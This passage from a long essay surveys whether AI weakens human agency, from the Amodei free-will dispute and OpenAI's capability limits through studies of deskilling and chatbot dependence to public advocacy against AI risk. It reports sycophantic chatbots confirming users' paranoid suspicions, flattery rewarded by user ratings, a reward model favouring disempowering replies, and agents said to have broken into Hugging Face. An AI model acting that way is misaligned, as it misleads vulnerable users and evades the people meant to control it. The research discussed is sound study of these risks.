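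Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that charge, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

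The dispute was about authority, which everyone involved says people should keep. "Free will" is a misleading name for it, since nobody was discussing whether human choices are free in the philosopher's sense. Amodei has a point about the slogans, because every company involved sells systems that do more and more work without supervision. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and distributing a society's resources is much closer to governing than to driving a car.

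His distinction works well where people agree on the goal. Almost everyone wants fewer crashes, so crash statistics can show whether a machine should drive. But people disagree about what a budget or a school system is for, and no record of good performance can settle that. The distinction also does little to address gradual disempowerment. Drafting a bill, deciding a benefit claim and choosing which hospital to close are all tasks, and a government could hand each of them to AI for good reasons without ever debating whether AI should govern.

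On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

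They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word in a text. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. The score may be useful for tracking how capable models are, but it doesn't measure how many decisions people have handed to them. The software that assigned the boy's school made one such decision, yet it would fall far below any limit on superintelligence.

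## Does everyday use of AI weaken people's own judgement, and what can users do?

Chatbots far too weak to be covered by any limit on superintelligence already help people choose schools, reply to their partners and decide whether to see a doctor. Some writers think this everyday use is the most immediate threat to human agency. They worry more about people losing the habit of making their own decisions, a form of enfeeblement, than about machines taking those decisions from them.

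In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits expected people to get worse at everyday judgements, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, as they made fewer of them. He also feared that recommendation software would leave less room for lucky discoveries, and that ChatGPT would end the writing assignments teachers use to train critical thinking. He dismissed talk of catastrophe because AI could not plan complicated tasks or reach the systems it would need. That dismissal is out of date, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later, but his argument about judgement still applies because people have more reason to delegate decisions as AI gets better at them.

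Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked hundreds of experts how people could stay resilient as AI spreads, and published their essays in 2026. One chapter, *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, is about the worry that everyday use of AI weakens people's judgement. Maggie Jackson, who writes books on distraction and uncertainty, calls complacency the biggest danger of the coming years. Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that makes tools for clinical research, expects most people to respond "with a despondent shrug". The futurist Jamais Cascio argues that resilient people know what they want, notice problems and keep a backup for when a system fails, and that today's AI can weaken all of these abilities. The essays are informed opinion and offer little evidence of their own.

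"Losing the habit of deciding" covers at least four processes. A person's skills can fade, or never form, because she doesn't use them. She can keep her skills but fail to apply them before accepting a confident answer. Flattering or persuasive answers can change what she believes. She can also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

### Skills that fade or never form

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants were assigned at random to get AI help or not, so differences between the groups are evidence that the help caused them.

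In the first experiment, people solved fraction problems for about 13 minutes. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the correct answer. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the group that had worked alone. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%. Pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

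This experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test if they had AI. That rule and an attention check removed 26% of the people who worked alone and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the other group 77%. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. The third experiment used reading passages and found larger gaps. The AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the other group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

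Brief AI help can therefore cause worse unaided work straight afterwards, but the evidence that it makes people give up is less consistent. Nobody knows how long either effect lasts, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately. Some participants may also have done worse because they were annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through, rather than because they had lost any ability. In *The Good Thing About Hard Things*, a blog post about the research, Newport asks whether AI tools harm "your ability to think", but fifteen minutes of fractions can't answer so broad a question.

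To study disuse properly, researchers need people who already had a skill and then stopped practising it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' work at Polish clinics before and after the introduction of AI that spots growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from about 28% before the introduction to 22% after it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. Even so, the finding is more worrying than the one about fractions, because these were experienced professionals and the missed growths could become cancers.

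Students, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) is a research review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for Stanford's AI Hub for Education. It identifies 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect from a collection of 1,686. Most of the new studies of students took place in universities, and few in American schools.

The review found that students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce their work, though neither use had consistent effects. In one trial, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. Another study, of an online maths course, found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on the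 kind they could paste in supervised tests, where cheating was harder. This study didn't assign anyone to use AI, but it has the advantage of covering students' ordinary behaviour over a long period.

In other trials, AI helped people learn. When 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic, those with AI knew more about it than those with ordinary resources, both immediately and a week later. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues found that people who practised writing with AI improved more than people who got feedback from human editors. In another of their experiments, people who only saw a cover letter written by AI did as well as those who had practised with AI, and the researchers concluded that AI may teach by example.

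In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the Harvard economist David Deming (2026) describes changing his mind after reading studies like these. He was pessimistic in January, but by November he had reviewed 75 studies and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He also looked for signs that researchers were hiding bad results. For 14 of the studies, researchers had published a plan before collecting data, and nine of those studies were positive, almost the same share as in the whole set.

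That is only mild reassurance, because Deming could count only papers that researchers had released, so a trial that was registered but never written up would still be missing. A simple count also gives a small trial as much weight as a large one. Meta-analyses pool results more formally, but *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in those on AI in education. The fact that all 39 were positive is itself a reason for suspicion, given how much the individual trials disagree. Stanford's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a more cautious conclusion from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that students' gains with AI often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to it.

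### Deferring to confident answers

People can keep a skill and still not use it. Suppose a woman can answer 70 of 100 questions about pensions correctly on her own, and a chatbot can answer 90. If she always accepts its answers, she gets 90 right. If she instead corrects half of its ten mistakes, she gets 95. Deferring to the chatbot is therefore sensible, and her own knowledge adds only five correct answers. But if she stops practising, she will lose those five without noticing, because she needs the same knowledge to spot the mistakes.

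The numbers don't apply to a question like whether she should retire early to look after her father. The chatbot has no record of being right about that, since the answer depends on what she cares about. Yet its advice may be written in the same confident prose, and she may trust it just as much.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this trust. Until recently, only people could sustain a fluent conversation on any subject, so readers treat fluent language as a sign of understanding. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that people may keep responding as if to a mind even when they know they are talking to a computer. If so, reminding oneself that "it's only a machine" won't be much protection.

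The evidence is thinner on deference than on learning. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed office workers and other professionals who use AI, and those who trusted it more reported thinking less critically about its output. This association doesn't show that trust causes less critical thinking, because easy tasks may lead people both to trust AI more and to think less critically. Jackson cites a well-known MIT study in which students barely remembered essays they had written with AI, but Liu and colleagues list it among the studies with small samples.

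### Flattery and persuasion

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or praise them at the expense of accuracy. Jackson mentions research from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which some popular models were 50% more sycophantic than people. She also reports that people who asked such models about a quarrel became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and that they trusted the flattering model more than a neutral one. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by randomly assigning people to different kinds of answer, so their results are evidence that the flattery caused these effects. However, they measured what people intended to do about the quarrel, not what happened to the relationship afterwards.

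Software can also change people's opinions without flattering them. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue, and their own opinions moved toward that side.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of these risks in real conversations. Researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had an AI model rate the conversations for three dangers: that users would come to believe something false, hand their moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic soon after the study, and two of his co-authors had also helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

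Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 that carried this risk. Risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three dangers, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

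The chatbot usually reinforced a suspicion the user already had, and seldom made up a delusion from nothing. A user might say that relatives and government agencies were watching him, and the chatbot would reply with words like "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". He would then come back with a larger suspicion. Other users asked it to write romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

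Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. But friends and horoscopes also confirm people's suspicions, and the study has no comparison group to show what these users would have believed without Claude. The ratings are also rough. The AI rater came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a moderate case as mild still counted as close.

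Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to the average one. Companies use people's ratings to train their models, and training on what users like in the moment may unintentionally reward flattery. Many of these users also kept asking for the answers that put them at risk, which complicates the idea that enfeeblement is something AI does to people.

### Companions and emotional dependence

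The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

Gallup's researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI makes people lonelier, or whether something else explains both. Most AI companion users in the survey did have a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one, and 33% used an AI companion. Even if the 7% without a strong friendship all used a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their relationship with the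 AI as middling than as high or low quality. Almost half of Australian users rated it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Two trials in the Stanford review tested cause and effect. In one, 134 university students either discussed a social problem with an AI companion every day for two weeks or wrote about it in a journal. The companions made students more confident about handling social situations. In the other, American college students used an AI well-being app for six weeks and became more resilient and socially connected, but the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. These results count against the claim that talking to an AI companion always does harm. However, the researchers chose tools meant to support students and followed them only briefly, so the results are weak evidence about what happens to somebody who spends a year with a commercial companion.

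The most troubling accounts come from people who say they can't stop using chatbots. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums. The most common theme was trouble with self-regulation, including dependence on chatbots, relapse and attempts to recover. One of the forums is for people who think they are addicted to chatbots, so its posts are not evidence of how common addiction is. They do show that some users feel they have lost control over their own behaviour.

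### Which advice has anyone tested?

Popular accounts and advice columns often tell people to attempt a task before asking AI. eWeek's *When ChatGPT Becomes CheatGPT, What Are We Actually Learning?* calls this "Struggle-First" and recommends 20 to 30 minutes of effort. Deming also thinks AI can be an exceptional tutor and critic for people who do their own thinking first.

The advice to wait before using AI has less support from trials than its popularity suggests. Walker and colleagues report no significant learning benefit from making American students attempt a task before they could use AI. In Spain, university students whose software decided whether and when they could use AI got better reading scores than students with unrestricted access, but did not score significantly better than students with no AI. Restricting AI use may therefore prevent some harm without improving learning. The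 review's findings also don't establish 20 or 30 minutes as the right time to wait.

Attempting the task first may do more to reduce deference to AI. In a trial with 42 American undergraduates, those who had to answer before consulting AI rated it less credible than did those who could use it freely. Whether this helped them is unclear, because a student who trusts AI less may also reject correct answers.

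Another common tip is to ask AI for hints and explanations instead of answers. eWeek mentions a randomised trial in Turkish high schools in which students who got direct answers from AI did 17% worse on exams than students who had never used it, while students whose AI tutor gave only hints showed no such drop. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems when later working alone, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints.

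The comparison from Liu and colleagues shows only an association, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, though neither group had AI help. These non-users were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too. A trial with 199 American college students found the opposite of the Turkish one. Students who immediately got the right answer with an explanation learned more than those whose chatbot offered encouragement and hints first. So a full answer can teach, at least when it comes with an explanation that the student reads.

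Advice to check what AI says is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that people who follow it become less deferential. In the trial with 42 undergraduates, students who had to verify the AI's output found it about as credible as students with no restrictions did. With so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. In another trial, with 179 students, those who were better at questioning and verifying AI's output learned more from ChatGPT, although they may have been better students generally. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs were most often about what other people think and feel. Checking helps least with these beliefs, because no source can confirm, for example, that a user's sister is a narcissist.

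The case for keeping some decisions and relationships free of AI is more indirect. The people who regretted sending messages Claude wrote might have been happier with clumsier ones of their own. In Gallup's survey, young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Neither finding shows that avoiding AI would improve anyone's judgement or friendships. Still, people who write their own apologies lose very little if this advice turns out to be wrong.

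Liu and colleagues say spending less time with AI might help "at the margins", but they didn't test this. If dependence works as the Reddit posts describe, the people who most need this advice will find it hardest to follow.

### When AI adds to autonomy

People who use less AI are often no more autonomous than those who use more, though much of this advice assumes they are. A blind man whose phone reads out his bank statement depends on software, but he no longer has to show a neighbour his finances. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may learn from a chatbot that her landlord has to return her deposit. Both can now act on their own judgement where they previously needed someone else's help.

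Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, work out what they value or act on those values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. Cascio would add that she needs a backup if the GPS fails. By either standard, a doctor who can no longer spot a growth without AI has lost more than a driver who can no longer read a map.

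AI may also be better than the help people had before. Deming reports that a randomised trial of Google's Guided Learning tool in Sierra Leone found very large gains in maths compared with ordinary lessons. Google makes the tool and published the result, and the comparison doesn't show that AI beats a good teacher. But many children don't have a good teacher, and it would be odd to warn them mainly about relying too much on a tutor.

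The same is true of personal advice. Gallup found that many young people with no close friendships of any kind also lacked a trusted adult outside the family. Telling such a teenager to ask a person instead of a chatbot isn't much help. She may also be more vulnerable to a chatbot's flattery, because she has nobody else to contradict it. Sharma and colleagues found that the risk of disempowerment rose with signs of distress or isolation. The people who could benefit most from a good chatbot may therefore also be the most at risk from a sycophantic one.

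### Willpower or design?

Liu and colleagues call changes in how individuals use AI "band-aids", because people will always be tempted by a tool that answers everything instantly. Cascio is equally doubtful about willpower, saying he has learned from thirty years of studying the future that changes in society rarely come from changes in human nature. He puts more hope in better tools.

Deming describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI, in which students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor then announced a supervised final, many students dropped the class, and the average fell to 49%. The final may have been harder, so AI may not explain the whole gap. Deming focuses on the incentives. An honest student who expects her classmates to cheat has to choose between her principles and her grade, and an unenforceable ban makes that choice worse, whereas a supervised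 exam removes it.

Other people's use of AI can also affect those who never use it themselves. In another Turkish trial, researchers gave secondary school teachers an AI tool, which the teachers mostly used to generate materials that they barely revised. Their students became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI, and test scores fell among the students of weaker teachers. Better study habits would not have protected these students from their teachers' decision.

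Better design isn't a proven answer either. Walker and colleagues found that educational AI tools don't always beat ordinary chatbots, and that researchers can't yet tell which features matter most. In one promising result from American middle schools, an AI tutor improved students' grasp of the material they practised, but only when the platform made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Unlike advice, that requirement didn't depend on students' self-control. Across the whole trial, though, students did no better on a later test.

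Many people might accept such rules. Jackson cites a study in which new users of a meditation app preferred a version with compulsory lessons to one that let them start immediately. But companies have a reason to avoid friction if users reward the easiest and most flattering answers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores chatbots' answers during training. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. Adults at home have no teacher to make them answer three questions first. They can look for tools that withhold answers or challenge their thinking, but whether such tools exist depends on what companies choose to sell and what governments require.

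## What are individuals told to do in public life, and what has it achieved?

Hardly anyone can change what an AI company sells or what a government requires by acting alone, but campaigners argue that millions of people could do it together, and many of them publish instructions. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours offers seven projects for people who can't work on the problem full time. He tells readers to pick one and start that week. His list begins with speaking candidly to friends, family and colleagues, followed by posting on social media and contacting elected representatives.

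Wiblin writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue has low salience, meaning that few people treat it as extremely important. He thinks raising its salience would move politicians, because they fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. In his view, a US government that made AI risk its top priority could stop the race to superintelligence with little difficulty, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the chips they need come from a handful of factories. He thinks China might agree to a treaty, and that if it didn't, the US could use concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage.

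Salience explains how a popular policy can fail. Suppose 70% of a district's voters want stricter rules on AI and 30% don't. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who sides with the majority gains 0.7% of the district's voters and loses 1.5%.

But making AI a higher priority might not produce the policy Wiblin wants. The Seismic Foundation found that people rank extinction last among their worries about AI, so a public that cared more might demand only protection for jobs. A government could also make AI its top priority to beat China. And sabotaging a nuclear power's most valued research is much more dangerous than its place at the end of a list of options suggests.

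*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* directs most of its demands at governments. Yudkowsky and Soares ask ordinary readers to write to their representatives, talk openly about the danger, protest lawfully, and otherwise go on living well. The book's website has a page for sending letters and a pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledge too.

ControlAI, the British nonprofit that pays for videos on popular channels, focuses on lawmakers. Its *How You Can Help* offers tools for contacting a representative by email, letter or phone in one to three minutes. People with five minutes a week can sign up for small tasks through a service called MicroCommit. Wiblin instead wants "personal, effortful contact". The difference matters because effort helps persuade a politician that a voter cares.

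### Talking and posting

Wiblin puts conversation first because people learn which opinions are respectable from those they trust. He suggests that people send material to acquaintances who are starting to worry, describe how their own thinking has changed, and explain their views in group chats where others find them credible. Someone they talk to might take a full-time job in the field. He thinks these conversations are worth having even outside the United States and China, since a smaller country could declare self-improving AI a national emergency and make it easier for others to follow.

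He welcomes the "huge cascading shift in attitudes" that he thinks has begun. Cascades can spread an opinion without adding any evidence for it, as Coxon's post showed. Wiblin's advice partly guards against this, because a person who explains the reasons for her alarm, rather than only announcing it, gives her friends something to examine.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, proposes a group called Firebell in *Memo* (Grace, 2026). Its members would endorse a statement that AI poses a dire threat and then "make noise". They might raise the subject at Thanksgiving, ring bells across a city at eight every evening, or ring them outside a laboratory that had taken a dangerous step. Leaderboards might track who recruits the most members. Grace hopes that one simple statement will keep the message from drifting. The idea is still a draft, and its success would depend on whether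 people know what to do when they hear the alarm, as they do with a fire bell.

Wiblin says he sees bots on X every day. He believes somebody is paying for them, though he doesn't know who, to make it look as though most people oppose regulating AI. Journalists and officials spend a lot of time on the site, so he wants ordinary people to correct that impression by repeatedly posting their actual views.

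The distortion is plausible, given the paid influencers that the Midas Project traced in November. It is much less clear whether sincere posts can correct it. An official who knows about the bots may discount everything she reads there, including posts from real constituents. Campaign groups can make this worse. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has an online form, *Reach Your Officials About AI*, that drafts an email about the issues a visitor selects. It then supplies a chatty message to share, which includes the words "today I actually did something about it". If a hundred people posted that message unchanged, their posts would look exactly like the problem Wiblin describes.

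### Writing to representatives

PauseAI is a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its *Take action* calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered", a gamer's term for a weapon that works far better than it should. Some evidence supports this claim for state legislatures.

Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about effective altruism, collected that evidence in *Writing Your Representatives*. He found two experiments in which researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from volunteers about a coming bill. In New Hampshire, legislators who received an average of three emails were 20 percentage points more likely to vote the way the volunteers wanted. In Michigan, phone calls raised support by 12 points. The legislators called in Michigan got 22, 33 or 65 calls each, and those who got 65 seemed, if anything, to be swayed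 less, though the study was too small to be sure.

A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails came from one in every thousand constituents. A member of the US House represents about 760,000, and would have to receive 760 messages on a bill to hear from the same share. Congressional offices each received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and may receive 3,000 now, so three emails would go unnoticed.

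Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on Congress. The Congressional Management Foundation asked senior staff what influences an undecided member. They ranked personal visits first, followed by individually written messages, lobbyists and form letters, though most gave even form letters some weight. Staff have an obvious reason to flatter constituents, and lobbyists told Dickens that politicians listen to lobbyists more. But when Camp and colleagues (2024) ran four field experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures, the lobbying had no significant effect. These experiments were a poor test because lobbying is built on long relationships, and the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice.

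A case from the 1980s suggests that a well-organised letter-writing campaign can help change a bill in Congress. In 1985, the House weakened a bill to clean up toxic waste, a year after passing a strong version (Fowler and Shaiko, 1987). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked its members in more than 200 districts to write to their representatives, and after five months of pressure the House passed a stronger bill by 391 votes to 33. The letters weren't the only cause, since representatives had supported such a bill before and toxic waste was already unpopular. But the letter writers all asked for the same thing, and their representatives could deliver it by voting.

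Much of the mail about AI lacks that advantage. When Dickens reviewed them, the letters on ControlAI's site and the book's site warned of extinction in general terms and didn't mention any bill. A general letter can still lead a member to take a meeting or sign a statement, but it gives her nothing to vote for. The messages also take so little effort to send that they won't count for much if staff judge how much a voter cares by the trouble she takes. One of ControlAI's tools writes an email to a British MP in less than a minute, and The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video made with the group.

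### What is one letter worth?

A letter about a bill changes the result if it changes the representative's vote and that vote decides the outcome. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that one letter does so. In the table below, the first figure for the state legislator comes from dividing Michigan's 12 points evenly among 22 calls. The other figures are guesses.

| Who gets the letter | Chance it tips the representative | Chance the representative tips the vote | Chance it changes the result |
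|---|---|---|---|
| State legislator, close vote | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Member of Congress, close vote | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Member of Congress, vote not close | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Dickens built a more careful model and reached figures close to the first two rows. He estimates that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages in a medium-sized state and 2.2 million in Congress. He got the Congress figure by scaling up the state figure by population, then doubling it because Congress probably gets more mail per person. His 90% range for Congress is 810,000 to 17 million messages, and he describes his confidence in the whole exercise as weak to moderate.

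Whether a one-in-a-million chance of passing a bill justifies an hour spent writing a letter depends on what the bill would do. Suppose it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans by one in a thousand. The letter would then save about a third of a life on average, which is a lot for an hour's work. If the vote isn't close, the figure falls to about a three-hundredth of a life. If the law also lowers the risk by only one in a million, the figure is a thousand times smaller still, and if the law drives research to a less careful country, the letter does harm. People may therefore disagree about the value of a letter even if they agree entirely about how Congress works.

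The table also treats each letter in isolation. Suppose ten members plan to vote against a bill, and two dozen calls to a member create a 12% chance that the member switches, as in Michigan. If the bill is one vote short, callers who reach only one of the ten have a 12% chance of passing it, while callers who reach all ten have a 72% chance. If the bill is five votes short, reaching one member can't pass it, and reaching all ten passes it about 0.4% of the time. The value of the same calls therefore depends on how close the vote is and on what other callers are doing. A person at home can't see either, but a campaign with a list of likely votes can.

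An organiser can also stop people from wasting effort. Judging by the 65-call group in Michigan, someone about to make the fortieth call to one office would do more good by calling another. Timing matters too, because many congressional offices sort mail into batches and report the biggest issues of the period to the member. Fifty letters may be more likely to make that list if they arrive in the week before a vote than if they are spread over a year.

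A campaign in California shows how easily people can overuse such estimates. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office received recommendations that included a cap on AI that improves itself and a way to shut down dangerous models. Ben AI Safety (2026), in *We’re Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, says that 23,552 calls would probably get the recommendations passed into law, citing Dickens's model. The organiser planned for 50 calls by December 1 and expected the total to reach 23,552 by May.

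The calculation doesn't match Dickens's own figures. He puts the cost of changing an outcome in California at $3.1 million, counting volunteers' time. His other estimates imply a cost of roughly $26 a message, so that comes to about 120,000 messages, five times the campaign's target. He may have changed the model since, but he also warned that it applies only to campaigns of ordinary size and that nobody can force a result by sending huge numbers of messages. The recommendations also weren't yet a bill, so callers were asking legislators to support something they couldn't vote on. The campaign also asked Californians to join a local group and think of ways to recruit others, which is more sensible than its calculation.

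### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI combines public letters with private meetings. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that by August 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers supported the group's campaign on extinction risk, and that the group had briefed over 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

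That is fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses of Parliament, but it is a lot for a small group with an alarming message. ControlAI says the lawmakers signed partly because they received thousands of messages from the public. This may be true of MPs, but several of the supporters sit in the House of Lords, whose members are unelected and have no constituents, so the briefings probably mattered more to them.

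The Canadian record gives a better idea of what the briefings do, because one man gave so many of them. Samuel, who wrote *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), is a researcher who left Yoshua Bengio's group and now leads ControlAI's efforts in Canada. Since July 2025 he has briefed more than 135 of the country's roughly 430 parliamentarians for at least half an hour each. Over 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the campaign's statement. If all of them attended his briefings, he persuaded about 30% of the parliamentarians he briefed.

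Those who agreed to meet him were probably more sympathetic than those who didn't, so he couldn't expect to persuade 30% of the rest. He also had no comparison group of parliamentarians he hadn't contacted. Even so, the results contradict the common assumption that politicians will avoid the subject of extinction. They are weak evidence that politicians will act on it, because a backbencher risks almost nothing by signing a statement and may vote differently when a bill threatens jobs in her district.

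### Voting, and the revolt against data centres

Campaigners can also try to replace politicians who won't listen. A vote is a blunt way to express a view on AI, because it also covers taxes, schools and everything else. Jess Craven writes a newsletter of daily political tasks for American progressives. In *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10* (Craven, 2026), published two days after Coxon's post, she told readers that the news about AI had sent her "into a spin". She put AI at the top of her list, but it had to compete for attention with protecting elections and helping a candidate in Maine. She blamed Congress's inaction on the industry's lobbying money. The industry's super PACs apply Wiblin's logic from the other side, since a politician who expects expensive attack ads has a strong reason to care about the issue.

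Ballot measures avoid this problem because voters decide a single question. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Voters sided against the data centres almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

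Local votes on data centres have produced more clear decisions than anything else individuals have done about AI. Each voter was deciding about a particular building nearby, and the result took effect without anyone having to convince Washington. But opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. People could have good reasons to vote against a data centre without ever having heard of superintelligence, and even those terrified of it might see little point in doing so, since the company can build the same centre in another county.

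The votes could still slow AI if enough places refuse, because the most capable systems need enormous amounts of computing power. But they would slow it indiscriminately, because a town can't tell whether the chips will train a system that escapes control or help a hospital read scans. The town also has no say over how carefully a company tests models trained elsewhere. If companies move to places with weaker local politics, the burdens fall on people less able to object.

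Campaigners who fear extinction would be making a mistake if they adopted popular arguments they don't believe. Some claims about water are exaggerated, as the comparison with Arizona's golf courses suggests, and people who join a cause because of the water will leave once a company finds a way to use less. Members of a coalition can work together while being open about their disagreements. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Washington Post that AI was the only issue to unite Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also support the declaration the four men endorsed. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, these allies don't necessarily share the movement's worst fears.

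### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI tells newcomers to join or start a local community, and to attend or organise a protest. Protest is supposed to work by attracting attention and showing that people care enough to give up their time. It also helps people who thought they were alone to find one another. These effects are harder to measure than turnout, and no AI company has publicly stopped developing a model because of a demonstration.

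In September 2025 three campaigners went on hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if the other leading companies stopped too. All three men ended their fasts without getting what they had asked for.

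Hunger strikes have worked best against people who are responsible for the striker's life. The British government held suffragettes in its prisons, so it had to release them, force-feed them or let them die, and each choice embarrassed it. An AI company has no such responsibility for someone fasting outside its office and can wait for them to leave. A fast does show that the striker is sincere, though not that they are right. Sincerity matters here because many people suspect that talk of doom is marketing.

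### Boycotts

A boycott is meant to hurt a company's income or reputation. QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026, asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its complaints were mainly about politics, including Greg Brockman's donation to a group supporting Donald Trump, and fear of human extinction was not the main reason people left. The campaign grew after OpenAI agreed at the end of February to supply the Pentagon.

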